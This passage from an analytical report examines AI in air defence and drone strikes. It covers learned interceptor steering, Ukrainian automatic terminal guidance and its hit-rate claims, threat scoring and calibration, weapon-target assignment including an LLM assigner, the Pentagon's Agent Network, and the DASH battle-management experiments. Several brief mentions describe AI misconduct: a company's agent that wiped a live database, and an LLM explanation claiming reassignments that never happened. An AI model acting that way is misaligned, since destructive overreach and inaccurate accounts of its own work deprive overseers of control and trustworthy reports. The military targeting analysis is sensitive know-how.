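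| Gaudet and colleagues, single step manoeuvre | 72% | 83% |

The networks did best where the target was hard to predict, and tied or lost where the task was simple. Distribution shift explains part of this. The fast, straight target was partly outside the range of speeds that van Hamersveld and colleagues used in training, and Gaudet and colleagues deliberately excluded the step manoeuvre from theirs. But a manoeuvre's absence from training does not reliably predict failure. The network that Gaudet and colleagues built had not been trained on a weave with an irregular rhythm either, yet it hit the weaving target 58% of the time, compared with 31% for the better conventional filter.

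The network of van Hamersveld and colleagues succeeded in 83% of chases from behind, but in only 47% of approaches at 45 degrees, where proportional navigation did better. It had trained mainly on chases from behind.

Gaudet translates the gain from 70% to 95% into interceptors saved. A single interceptor with the learned autopilot misses 5% of the time and one with the conventional autopilot misses 30%, so matching the learned system takes

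$$\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.30} \approx 2.5$$

conventional interceptors. This assumes that their misses are independent. In Gaudet's own results, the conventional autopilot hit 98% of targets making a step manoeuvre but only 47% of weaving ones. A target that weaves past the first interceptor will probably trouble the second as well, so even 2.5 may be too few.

The 95% also applies to flight control alone, because Gaudet supplied every system with the target's true relative velocity, which can raise the score considerably. In the simulation by Gaudet and colleagues, the interceptor hit 91% of dodging targets when it had the true velocity and 62% when it relied on the network-assisted estimate. The two simulations differ in some details, so the same 29-point drop may not apply to Gaudet's 95%, but a complete interceptor would very likely score well below that figure.

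### From the simulator to the airfield

Only van Hamersveld and colleagues flew their network against a real target. They worked up to it in stages at a Dutch airfield. The aircraft first flew towards a stationary virtual target, a computer-generated box in its camera image, and intercepted it in five of six attempts. Against a moving virtual target, it succeeded in four of eight. It missed by a few metres in two attempts, and the team aborted the other two when the aircraft steered away, probably because the filter had produced a position estimate unlike any in training.

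In the final stage, the target was a second model aircraft, which flew a rectangular pattern while its pilot dodged. The team counts three of six attempts as interceptions, though in each of these the pilots took over at the last moment to avoid a collision. The target's flight log was corrupted, so the team estimated the closest distances from video as 3.3, 6.0 and 8.1 metres. The true distances in the last two cases were probably smaller, since the interceptor then passed under the target. Still, only the first is close to the 3-metre standard used in the simulation.

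Three successes in six attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%. The team did not test the two classical methods in flight, so the flights can't show whether the network beats them outside the simulator. The team also trained more than 120 networks and reports on the one that worked in flight, so it is unclear how often the method produces a usable network.

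The test target was easier to intercept than the drones that motivate the work. Van Hamersveld and colleagues say Shahed-type attack drones fly at an altitude of 1 to 2 km and at more than 250 km/h. The test target flew at 90 metres and about 54 km/h. The interceptor's top speed is around 144 km/h, which is too slow to catch a Shahed from behind.

Flight control carried over best from the simulator to the real aircraft. The network could still fly the aircraft even though an error in the simulator had made turning about twice as hard as in reality. The team reasonably takes this as a sign of robustness. But they found the error only after the flights, so a passable flight result is weak evidence that the simulator is accurate. They also tested several explanations for why the network keeps swinging the rudder from side to side, including a better view of the target and a braking effect, but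 confirmed none.

Perception carried over less well. In one attempt, the detector locked onto a bird or another aircraft, and the people on the ground, who had checked the video before switching the network on, mistook it for the target. The detection soon faded, but the interceptor kept flying towards the estimated position of the object, which was no longer in view. It was still flying normally 3.7 seconds after the last detection. Van Hamersveld and colleagues regard this persistence as a strength because it carries the aircraft through short gaps in detection, but the aircraft persists whether or not the original detection was correct.

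*Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoided the perception problem. A real quadcopter chased a simulated opponent in an 8 by 8 by 5 metre indoor arena, while a motion-capture system supplied its exact position and the network ran on a computer on the ground. The network was trained in simulation and flew the real quadcopter without further training. This supports the finding that learned flying skills can transfer, but it has little bearing on a battlefield, where exact positions are unavailable.

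### Hit rates in Ukraine

The learned steering in these papers is mostly experimental, but Ukrainian forces already use a simpler automatic final approach on large numbers of small attack drones. The pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a target on the video screen and selects it. Software then follows the target in the image and steers the drone into it, even if the radio link fails. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) places this kind of terminal guidance among the narrow, predictable tasks for which machine learning is easiest to add to drones. As of September 2026, *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку*, an overview from the Ukrainian news agency UNN, still said that AI could not fully replace the operator.

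According to CSIS, automatic guidance raises the share of drones that hit their target from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. CSIS supports this with interviews in which several people from Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed the figures were correct. It presents no trial data, and some of the companies sell the guidance software.

The 80% figure also predates most of the experience that could support it. In July 2024, a Ukrainian official told a news agency that hit rates had fallen to 30–50% for most units and to as little as 10% for new pilots, mainly because of jamming. The same official, whom The Christian Science Monitor cited later that year, predicted a hit rate of about 80% for drones with AI. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law makes such guidance modules, later told the Kyiv Independent that one brigade using them had raised its hit rate from 20% to 80%,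 but he called the results preliminary. Bondar told the same newspaper that she suspected marketing was behind much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones.

The "three to four times" figure in the CSIS findings applies to average or inexperienced pilots. CSIS reports that highly skilled pilots already hit 30–50% of the time without the software, so a rise to 75% would mean 1.5 to 2.5 times as many hits.

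CSIS also reports that units now need only one or two drones per target, down from eight or nine. This is roughly what the hit rates imply, so it adds little separate evidence. A unit needs an average of about eight drones per hit at a 12% hit rate and 1.3 at 75%.

Hits also vary in how much damage they do. According to CSIS, the software gets a drone within a "reasonable radius" of the target, so the drone will probably strike a tank but not necessarily a vulnerable part of it. A skilled pilot with a working link may hit less often but do more damage per hit.

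Breaking Defense (2025) reported Bondar's estimate that the Ukrainian military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, up from 0.5%. It combined this estimate with the hit rates to infer "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power". But if the number of drones stays the same and half of them hit three or four times as often, the number of hits rises by a factor of only 2 to 2.5.

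Reports of how well the guidance works vary. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot with the callsign Mex said that a strike on an apparent Russian tank 20 km away would have been impossible without it. Bohdan, a pilot in Ukraine's 110th Mechanized Brigade whose unit had tested AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press (2025) that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and did badly against vehicles driving over uneven ground. CSIS, however, describes one widely used system as able to strike targets moving at up to 80 km/h.

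A substantial improvement is still plausible, because jamming near the target causes many of the failures, and a drone that no longer needs the link at that point avoids them. Confirming a fourfold improvement would require comparing similar pilots attacking similar targets under similar jamming, with and without the software. If commanders give the drones with the software to better units, or save them for targets that are easy to lock onto, the effect of those choices would be wrongly credited to the software.

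### Losing the link means losing the chance to call off the attack

A drone pilot needs the radio link both to see a reason to stop an attack and to send the command to stop. If jamming cuts the link after the pilot has selected a target, an ordinary drone usually fails, but a drone with automatic final approach continues and nobody can call it back.

CSIS gives one kilometre as the average distance at which such software recognises targets in combat. At 20 metres a second, a drone covers that distance in 50 seconds. If only a portable jammer around the target blocks the link, the pilot loses contact for about 10 to 15 seconds. The situation at the target can change a lot in either period. In the previous section's example, people noticed the farmer only after about 40 seconds, and a pilot who had lost the link could not have spared him.

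The software is a poor substitute for that pilot. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that AI on Ukrainian drones could tell a tank from a person, but that telling a soldier from a civilian was still an unsolved problem. The tracker may also switch from the chosen vehicle to a similar one nearby. In the Dutch trials, the pilots could turn the network off whenever it followed the wrong object or came too close, but only if they had a working radio link.

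CSIS describes Ukrainian practice as keeping a human in the loop, with operators able to override the drone's autonomous functions. In the same report, CSIS explains that a drone can lock onto its target from outside the jammer's range and proceed "without a human in the loop". Both descriptions are accurate because they apply to different moments of the same attack. A person approves the target, but nobody can stop the drone once the link fails. Such a drone still does not fit the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, because a person chose the target.

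Wood and colleagues hold that the problems of last-stage autonomy are generally limited to reliability, predictability and mistaken targeting. This omits the problem of a pilot being unable to call off a strike. If a perfectly reliable drone cannot be recalled, it will hit the vehicle its pilot selected even if the pilot has since seen a reason to spare it.

If designers program a drone to break off whenever it loses its link, anyone with a jammer can stop the attack, and defeating jammers is the main reason for buying the software. One compromise is to limit where and for how long the drone may continue alone. A fibre-optic cable avoids the problem as long as it stays intact, but it can't reach targets deep inside Russia. The Kyiv Independent sees no chance that Ukraine will soon let drones select their own targets on those strikes, because the drones spend too much time over cities and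 civilians.

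## Threat assessment and the assignment of weapons

The air-defence crew from the first section may face dozens of tracks with only a few interceptors, whereas a Ukrainian drone pilot picks one target and attacks it with one drone. The crew has to judge which objects are hostile and how urgent each one is, then decide where to send the interceptors. Software can help with both tasks by giving each track a threat score.

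### Scores with hand-set weights

*An Application of Evidential Networks to Threat Assessment*, by Benavoli, Ristic and colleagues, defines threat assessment as an estimate based on evidence about an enemy platform's intent and capability. Radar measures neither, so crews rely on cues. Liebhaber and Feher studied how US Navy crews assess threats and built a model from the results in *Air Threat Assessment*. The cues include the aircraft's speed, altitude, heading, distance and identification reply, whether it is in a civilian air lane, and whether it has weapons under its wings.

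The simplest program puts each cue on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (alarming), multiplies it by a weight that an expert chose, and adds up the results. For an unknown aircraft approaching the air base, the sum might look like this:

| Cue | Reading | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification reply | none | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.400 |
| Heading | almost straight at the base | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.225 |
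| Distance | 60 km | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.080 |
| Speed | 250 m/s | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.090 |
| **Threat score** | | | | **0.795** |

An officer who doubts this score can see that the missing reply accounts for half of it. If a friendly reply arrives, the score drops to 0.395. The score depends on weights that somebody picked, so a score of 0.795 does not mean the aircraft has a 79.5% chance of being hostile.

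*A Method of Risk Analysis and Threat Management Using Analytic Hierarchy Process* (Sahni and Das, 2026) describes a more systematic way to choose the weights for threat criteria. An expert compares the criteria two at a time and judges how much more one matters than the other. The six criteria (range, speed, altitude, lethality, intent and angle of attack) require 15 comparisons, which software converts into weights. The software then ranks the targets by how close each is to a hypothetical worst case.

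Sahni and Das publish their weights, so a reader can check them and find several problems. Intent has a weight of 0.15 in one table and 0.0085 in another. The six weights in the first table add up to 0.86 instead of 1, apparently because they come from a different table that compares nine types of target. The rules rate a close, fast fighter on a strike mission as a high threat, but the final ranking puts the fighter eighth out of nine, below a category called "other" that the rules rate as low. The simulation is also weak evidence, because it has A-10 attack aircraft flying at two and a half times the speed of sound, which no A-10 can reach. A reader can find these errors with a calculator, but nobody could find similar errors by reading through a million trained weights.

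Adding up cues also ignores how the meaning of a cue depends on context. A weighted sum gives low altitude the same contribution everywhere, although a low-flying aircraft is alarming over the open sea and normal two kilometres from a runway. Designers can write exceptions, but the list soon gets long.

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables linked by probabilities, such as the probability that a friendly aircraft fails to reply. Despite the name, it is not a neural network. *A Bayesian network approach to threat evaluation* (Johansson and Falkman, 2008) describes a threat evaluation system built this way to handle imperfect observations. Evidential networks, which Benavoli and colleagues use, can also represent ignorance. An evidential network with no information about an aircraft can leave open whether it is hostile or harmless, while a Bayesian network must still divide its probability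 between the two. *An Evidential Network Approach Applied to Threat Evaluation in Above Water Warfare*, an Australian defence report, concludes that the evidential approach is more likely to rank threats realistically but is significantly more complex mathematically. That complexity can make a threat score hard for an officer to check, even without a neural network.

### What a learned score adds

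A neural network can use the same cues and many more, including the whole history of a track. Its last layer produces a number $z$, which a standard function squeezes into the range from 0 to 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The main advantage of a neural network is that it can learn combinations of cues. If the training data contain enough low-flying aircraft both over the sea and near runways, the network can learn to score the two cases differently without anyone writing an exception. It also applies the same calculation to every track throughout a night shift.

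In exchange, the officer loses the column of contributions, because no single weight in the network corresponds to an input such as the missing reply. An analyst can rerun the network with the reply changed from "none" to "friendly" and see how far the score falls, but the result holds only for that track. The same change might barely affect another track's score, whereas with the hand-set weights above it always changes the score by 0.4.

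Real attacks on air bases are rare, so there are also few recordings of hostile tracks to train on. Developers can instead use exercises, simulations or invented tracks that experts label. A network trained on expert labels reproduces the experts' opinions, including their mistakes. A network trained on exercises in which the "enemy" team always takes off from the northern airfield may treat arrival from the north as a sign of hostility, much as the networks in Shaya's tests recognised vehicles by the ground around them.

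### Why most flagged tracks can be harmless

Suppose that one track in 1,000 is hostile. A classifier catches 99% of the hostile tracks and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 tracks, this gives:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hostile tracks | 99 | 1 |
| 99,900 other tracks | 999 | 98,901 |

The share of flagged tracks that are hostile is therefore

$$\frac{99}{99+999} \approx 9\%$$

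The classifier labels 99% of tracks correctly, yet about ten out of eleven of its alarms are false. This happens because the base rate, the share of tracks that are hostile, is so low that the 1% of harmless aircraft it mislabels outnumber the hostile aircraft it detects.

During a raid, one track in ten might be hostile, and about 92% of the same classifier's alarms would then be correct. To judge how far to trust an alarm, a crew needs some idea of the base rate as well as the manufacturer's accuracy figure. In a war nobody knows the base rate exactly, and the enemy can change it by sending decoys. Over a battery's own territory, many of the harmless aircraft are friendly, and air-defence crews have shot some of them down.

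Only one of the 98,902 unflagged tracks in the table is hostile. Under these assumptions, the classifier is very good for helping a busy crew decide which tracks to set aside, but its flags are poor grounds for firing.

Developers would have to cut the false-flag rate from 1% to 0.1% for half the alarms to be real. Alternatively, the crew can add a second check. If it has the same error rates and also flags the track, the chance that the track is hostile rises from 9% to about 91%, provided the two checks err independently. A call to air traffic control comes fairly close to meeting that condition, but a second program that reads the same radar track doesn't.

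### Calibration

Like a detector's confidence score, a threat score is calibrated if it matches how often it is right. For example, 90% of tracks scored 0.9 should be hostile. Calibration is harder to check for threat scores because often no one finds out whether the track was hostile. An aircraft that turned back 40 km from the base may have been flown by an attacker who lost his nerve or by a private pilot who noticed a navigation error.

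The mix of the training data matters as well. Because hostile tracks are rare, developers may train on a set in which half the tracks are hostile, so that the network sees enough of them. A network that is perfectly calibrated on this set will give scores that are far too high in ordinary use. If the mix is the only thing that differs, the correction is

$$\frac{p_{\text{real}}}{1-p_{\text{real}}} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1}{999}$$

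where 1 to 999 are the odds that a track is hostile when the base rate is one in 1,000.

| Score after training on an even mix | Real chance that the track is hostile |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 9% |
| 0.999 | 50% |

All three scores look like near certainty on a screen, but the last track is more than fifty times as likely to be hostile as the first. The correction doesn't change the order of the tracks, so an officer could still work down the list from the top. The uncorrected scores become a problem when another program uses them in a calculation.

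### Why motion does not reveal intent

Even a calibrated score won't help much if the inputs look the same for hostile and harmless aircraft. In Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, a new observation changes the odds that an aircraft is hostile by the following factor:

$$\frac{P(\text{motion}\mid\text{hostile})}{P(\text{motion}\mid\text{harmless})}$$

An airliner whose route passes over a warship approaches it at a steady speed on a constant heading, and so might an attacker. If both are equally likely to fly that path, the likelihood ratio is 1, and observing the path doesn't change the odds that the aircraft is hostile. A larger network or ten times as many radar readings won't change this. An attacker can exploit this by flying along a civilian corridor at airliner speed. Other motion is more informative, such as a dive at an air base at three times the speed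 of sound, because almost nothing harmless moves that way.

People misread intent too. In 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. In *Mapping Artificial Intelligence to the Naval Tactical Kill Chain*, Johnson, Green and colleagues cite this as a case of time-critical decision-making under stress and hope that AI can support crews in such situations. AI could help much more by bringing together evidence from outside the track, such as flight plans, radio contact, or intelligence about which aircraft left which airfield, than by improving the analysis of the flight path alone.

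Some threat models take an aircraft's intent as an input instead of inferring it. In the model of Sahni and Das, intent has values such as "strike", "bombing" and "surveillance". They report that a cargo aircraft on its way to attack the base ranks as a very high threat at close range. It ranks this high because the input already included its intent to attack, which is what the crew would most want to find out.

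Johnson and colleagues divide the engagement chain into 28 functions and note that those with more decision risk often require a person. Judging a threat's urgency comes well before the order to fire, but the resulting score goes directly into the assignment of weapons, so automating this function may be less safe than it looks.

### Sharing out the interceptors

The basic weapon-target assignment problem, as Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues (2026), in *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems*, write it, is to minimise

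$$\sum_{j} V_j \prod_{i} (1-p_{ij})^{x_{ij}}$$

Here $V_j$ is the value of threat $j$, which sets its priority, and $p_{ij}$ is the probability that weapon $i$ destroys it. The variable $x_{ij}$ is 1 if the plan assigns weapon $i$ to threat $j$ and 0 otherwise. The product is the chance that the threat survives everything fired at it, so the sum is the expected value of the threats that get through. A crew could set $V_j$ by multiplying the threat score by the importance of whatever the threat might hit.

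This problem is hard to compute because the number of possible plans grows very quickly with the number of weapons and threats. Ten interceptors and ten threats allow ten billion plans, and 200 of each allow a number of plans with 461 digits. According to Pytlak and colleagues, solving the basic form at that size takes at least several tens of minutes. However, better formulations can now handle more than 10,000 weapons and targets in the static version, in which all the threats are known at the start. In the dynamic version, new threats appear and the crew sees how earlier shots turned out. Pytlak and colleagues deal with this version by planning several stages ahead, carrying out the first stage, and then planning again.

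A fast, exact solver still depends on the values it receives. Suppose the crew has two interceptors left, each with an 80% chance of destroying what it is fired at. Track A is a cruise missile with a threat score of 0.9. Track B is a transport aircraft with a broken transponder and should have a score of 0.1, but an error at the identification step raises this to 0.95. Both are heading for equally important buildings, so the threat scores can serve as the values. The solver picks the plan with the lowest sum:

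| Plan | Sum if B has 0.1 | Sum if B has 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Both interceptors at A | **0.136** | 0.986 |
| One at each | 0.200 | **0.370** |
| Both at B | 0.904 | 0.938 |

If the score is right, the solver assigns both interceptors to the missile, which then has a 4% chance of getting through. If the score is wrong, the solver still works correctly, but the missile has a 20% chance of getting through and the transport aircraft has an 80% chance of being destroyed.

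A much smaller error would have been enough to change the plan. A second interceptor matters only if the first misses, so it adds far less than the first one sent at any target. The plan therefore changes as soon as B's score exceeds 0.18, a fifth of A's. Poor calibration can have the same effect. If two tracks have raw scores of 0.99 and 0.90, the solver sends one interceptor at each. But if their real chances of being hostile are 9% and 0.9%, as in the calibration example, it should send both interceptors at the first track.

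The formula also counts only the threats that get through, with no penalty for shooting down a harmless aircraft. If the crew has a third interceptor, the solver sends two at the missile and one at the transport aircraft, even when the scores are correct and the aircraft is 90% likely to be harmless. A crew can prevent this by giving the solver only tracks that an officer has declared hostile. Designers can instead add a penalty to the formula, but then somebody has to decide how large it should be.

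When the inputs are this uncertain, a simple rule can do nearly as well as an exact solution. In *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied a defence that fires in rounds and sees after each round which threats have survived. Spreading the shots evenly is optimal if all threats are equally hard to destroy. If the threats differ, but the number of shots per round keeps pace with the number of threats, the even spread needs on average at most a fixed number of rounds more than the optimal plan. They recommend it particularly when nobody knows how hard each threat is to destroy.

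All the threats in their model are real, though. Spreading interceptors evenly assigns as many to a decoy as to a missile. With twelve interceptors of the kind above and six missiles, each missile gets two interceptors and has a 96% chance of being destroyed in the first round. If six convincing decoys are added, each missile gets only one interceptor, and the chance falls to 80%.

### A language model as the assigner

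Conventional methods solve the assignment well, but Autenrieb and Ostermann (2025) argue in *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* that the weakness of these methods is their weights. A typical program scores each pairing of interceptor and target by distance, closing speed, threat level and context, and somebody has to decide how much each factor counts. Autenrieb and Ostermann, of the German Aerospace Center, call these weights brittle and dependent on the scenario. They gave the same kinds of numbers to gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and asked it to choose the assignments without fixed weights.

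The simulation was two-dimensional, with three defended sites, ten incoming targets and ten interceptors already in the air. At each decision point, the model received the distances, closing speeds, times to impact, threat levels, site priorities and previous assignment. It had to return a list with one target number for each interceptor. Other software checked the format and repeated the query if the list was invalid. After repeated failures, a conventional solver took over. Between decisions, the interceptors steered by proportional navigation.

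Each query took one to two seconds, and the interceptors stopped all ten targets within 290 simulated seconds. Autenrieb and Ostermann report that three conventional methods achieved "similar or comparable" performance, but they give no figures for the comparison. One of these, the Hungarian algorithm, uses a table of scores for each pairing of interceptor and target to find the best possible assignment when there are as many interceptors as targets. With ten of each, it takes a tiny fraction of a second.

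It is also unclear how much the language model contributed to the success. Autenrieb and Ostermann generate the first assignment with the Hungarian algorithm or at random, then prompt the model to keep the previous assignment unless a change is clearly better. They praise the consistency of the assignments over the engagement. But if the run began with the Hungarian algorithm's assignment, a program that simply repeated it might also have stopped all ten targets, and they report no test of this.

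The method has no numerical weights, but its prompt still includes the usual preferences for short distances, high closing speeds, little time to impact and protection of the most important sites. The model has to trade these off in a way that nobody can read. Autenrieb and Ostermann consider the result easier to interpret because the model can produce an explanation in words. According to the explanation in their sample exchange, two interceptors have been reassigned, but the list of targets is identical to the previous one. The exchange is only an illustration, but a format check would miss this kind of error.

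The test also included little of what makes air defence difficult. The targets did not evade, the model had complete information, and the threat levels were supplied to it, so the experiment does not test whether a language model can judge hostility or notice a wrong score. Autenrieb and Ostermann leave evasive targets and thorough benchmarking to future work. Today's models are far stronger than gpt-4o-mini and would probably make fewer mistakes, but no model can achieve a lower value of the sum that an exact solver minimises. A language model's advantage over a solver would be reading information that isn't in the table, such as a message that one of the three sites has been evacuated, but every input about the situation in this experiment was a number.

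### Agent Network

The Pentagon wants to use agents on written reports and databases as well as numbers. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) listed a project called Agent Network, which covers work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The Department of War is the Trump administration's new name for the Department of Defense, and "kill chain" is the military's usual term for the engagement chain. Stanley (2026), the department's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in May in *Written Statement for the Record* that the military's Indo-Pacific command was co-leading the project.

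The Department of War launched its Agent Network project on 25 June. According to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the project's agents continuously scan defence intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The project builds on software from Palantir, which supplies the Maven Smart System, and from Lumbra, which coordinates AI agents on government systems. MeriTalk reported that human-supervised agents would support operational planning, "predictive targeting" and decision-making.

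The department's announcement includes no example of an option, no measured time and no error rate, although Air Force planning experiments have timed comparable software. "Within seconds" refers to how quickly an option appears, and a commander still needs time to judge whether it is good. If an option rests on twenty intelligence reports, reading them could take most of an hour.

The Department of War also states that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. This is probably accurate in that a person has to choose an option before anything happens. But if agents search thousands of reports and present three options, the commander is unlikely to see what they discarded. With the error rates of the classifier above, agents that examined 100,000 items, of which 100 mattered, would produce 999 false leads along with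 99 real ones. The department's statement is also narrower than the January strategy, whose wording allows for agents that do more than advise.

Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* reports several doubts about such agents. Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, argued in July 2025 that people can give agents tasks that need more computation than a language model can perform. A model does a limited amount of arithmetic for each token, which is a word or part of a word. According to the time-hierarchy theorem, some problems need more computing time than any fixed limit allows. If a model answers such problems anyway, some of its answers will be wrong.

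The theorem does limit what a model can work out by itself, but an agent can also write out more intermediate steps or run another program, such as a conventional solver to assign 200 interceptors. The theorem also doesn't imply that searching and summarising intelligence reports is too hard. Bad input seems a more pressing worry for Agent Network, because a wrong label in a database can produce a wrong option however much the model computes.

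Illia Pashkov, who founded SINT Labs and edits The Agent Times, told Defense One that he had watched agents compress weeks of analysts' work into an afternoon. He worried about a confident agent working without limits, a logbook or a person responsible for the decision, and mentioned a company whose agent had wiped a live database. The department promises rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight for Agent Network, although whether anyone can test such agents adequately is a difficult question. A useful logbook would have to record the leads the agents dropped as well as the options they presented.

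An intelligence security official outside the programme told Defense One that tracking the performance of all the agents that department staff now build for themselves was a major challenge, and that governing them all would be nearly impossible. Stanley put the number deployed through the department's general AI platform at more than 60,000. If one reviewer could check one agent per working day, checking them all once would take about 240 person-years. A department of that size could find 240 reviewers, so "nearly impossible" may be too strong for a single round. But reviewers would have to check an agent again whenever somebody updated its model or data, because the update could change its behaviour.

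## How much time AI saves

The Pentagon promises that Agent Network will produce options "within seconds," but producing options is only one stage of the work. Time to an option is measured until a person or program has produced a plan, time to a decision until someone with the authority to choose has picked one, and time to a correct effect until the chosen action has worked against the right object. The most impressive published figures measure time to an option, and advocates infer from them that decisions and effects come faster too.

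### Three experiments in Las Vegas

The best-documented figures come from the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of experiments that the US Air Force began in Las Vegas in 2025. In each experiment, which lasted about two weeks, software developers wrote tools for one step of battle managers' work while sitting beside them. Battle managers direct aircraft and match them to tasks. The crews worked on simulated, unclassified scenarios, which allowed companies and allies to take part.

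In DASH-1, the tools had to work out which actions were possible, permissible and desirable, from attacking a target to resupplying a friendly unit. Four companies and one Air Force team built them for American and Canadian battle managers, according to the Air Force's own account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025). DASH-2 dealt with choosing the best available weapon system for an identified target. Six companies and a military team took part (Department of War, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, 2025).

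The tools in DASH-3 had to generate complete courses of action. A bomber's plan, for example, included its route and the tankers, reconnaissance and jamming it would need. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that six companies and an Air Force team again supplied the tools, and that British operators joined the Americans and Canadians.

| | DASH-1 (April 2025) | DASH-2 (July 2025) | DASH-3 (September 2025) |
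|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | no time published | three plans in about 16 minutes | about 19 minutes |
| With AI tools | average decision time cut sevenfold | ten plans in about eight seconds | under one minute |
| Reported quality | errors on par with people's | accuracy on par with people's | best tool 97% viable, people 48% |

DASH-1 came closest to measuring time to a decision. The battle managers all worked through a scenario with their usual equipment, then a similar one with the new software, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The Air Force could have separated the effect of practice from that of the software by having half the crews start with the software.

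The software in DASH-1 also responded to only a little over twice as many problems as the people had alone, and produced three times as many valid solutions. If decision time had been the only limit, a sevenfold cut should have allowed seven times as many responses. The scenario may not have contained that many problems, or another part of the work may have become the bottleneck. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* noted that officials called these results an "initial analysis".

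The official speed figures for DASH-3 are also slightly inconsistent. The Air Force says the tools were "up to 90% faster", which would reduce 19 minutes to about two, but a time of under one minute is a reduction of about 95% or more.

### Where "400 times faster" comes from

Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the Air Force programme behind DASH, gave reporters the DASH-2 times at a conference in September 2025. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) converted them into a time per plan:

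$$\frac{960\text{ s}}{3} = 320\text{ s}, \qquad \frac{8\text{ s}}{10} = 0.8\text{ s}, \qquad \frac{320}{0.8} = 400$$

The arithmetic is right, but it counts every additional plan as a gain, even though a commander normally carries out only one. The wait for a set of options fell by a factor of 120, from 960 seconds to eight.

Additional plans help only if somebody can compare them. In DASH-2, two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each would need 50 minutes for one problem, three times as long as the people took to write three plans themselves. The software can rank the solutions, but then the ranking largely determines which one is chosen. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, argues that exploring many courses of action keeps options open as a situation develops. This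 helps if the crew can return to the unused plans later and those plans still fit the situation.

### Whether the plans would have worked

The Department of War described the accuracy of the DASH-2 software as "on par with human performance", while Claude said that the AI's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". Both statements can be true, because people's plans have flaws too. According to the official account, one tool's recommendations were valid 70% of the time, and a single adjustment would have raised this to an estimated figure of more than 90%.

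Even at equal accuracy, the software leaves the crew with more faulty plans to find. If 70% of plans are valid, a set of ten contains three faulty ones on average, while a set of three contains about one.

The errors were also subtle. Claude gave the example of a plan that didn't account for which sensor suited the weather. Such a plan might send an aircraft with an ordinary camera to find a target under cloud, when radar would have worked. The target and the weapon could both be correct, so a reviewer would notice the problem only by comparing the aircraft's sensors with the forecast. Claude attributed the errors to the two weeks of development and expected later versions to make fewer, but wanted a person to check the plans for the foreseeable future.

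The 97% in DASH-3 is the best tool's rate, while the 48% is people's typical rate. The difference looks like the improvement Claude expected, but the Air Force has not published figures for the other tools or for the best crew. Chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Even if the 97% came from only 33 independent plans, the tool's true rate would very probably be above 84%.

The test conditions are a better reason for doubt, and Ohlund listed several in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately gave people trained mainly in air operations unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship, and put them under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare, though Ohlund said in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’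 and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* that the group also included senior people. Everyone worked with unclassified substitutes for the data they normally use. The people and the software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the people often forgot parts of it.

The 48% is therefore not a fair measure of how well an experienced staff does its usual work. But in war, tired people also face unfamiliar problems, and the test may be fairly realistic for those conditions. A program that retains every line of a briefing would be useful then.

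DASH-3 also can't show that the tools had stopped making the weather error. The simulation could not fully model weather, so the organisers announced its effects themselves, such as a closed airfield or a delay. A tool could respond correctly to a closed airfield and still choose the wrong sensor for cloudy conditions.

### From an option to a decision

Suppose a crew needs 30 minutes from receiving a target to issuing an order. It spends 16 minutes writing plans and 14 checking them, obtaining approval and passing on the order. If software reduces the 16 minutes to eight seconds, the whole process takes 14 minutes and eight seconds, so it is about 2.1 times faster. In general, if a step takes up a share $f$ of the total time and becomes $k$ times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

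$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/k}$$

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. Here $f$ is 16/30 and $k$ is 120. Even if planning took no time, $S$ would rise only from 2.12 to 2.14, so an even faster planner would save this crew little extra time.

The other 14 minutes may increase. Suppose the crew had spent six of them checking its three plans, at two minutes each. Checking ten plans at the same pace would take 20 minutes and bring the whole process to just over 28 minutes, eliminating nearly all the time saved. The crew could check only three of the ten, but it would then depend on the software to choose those three. The crew may also have to finish the plans. Ashley Nguyen, a lieutenant who took part in DASH-3, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on.

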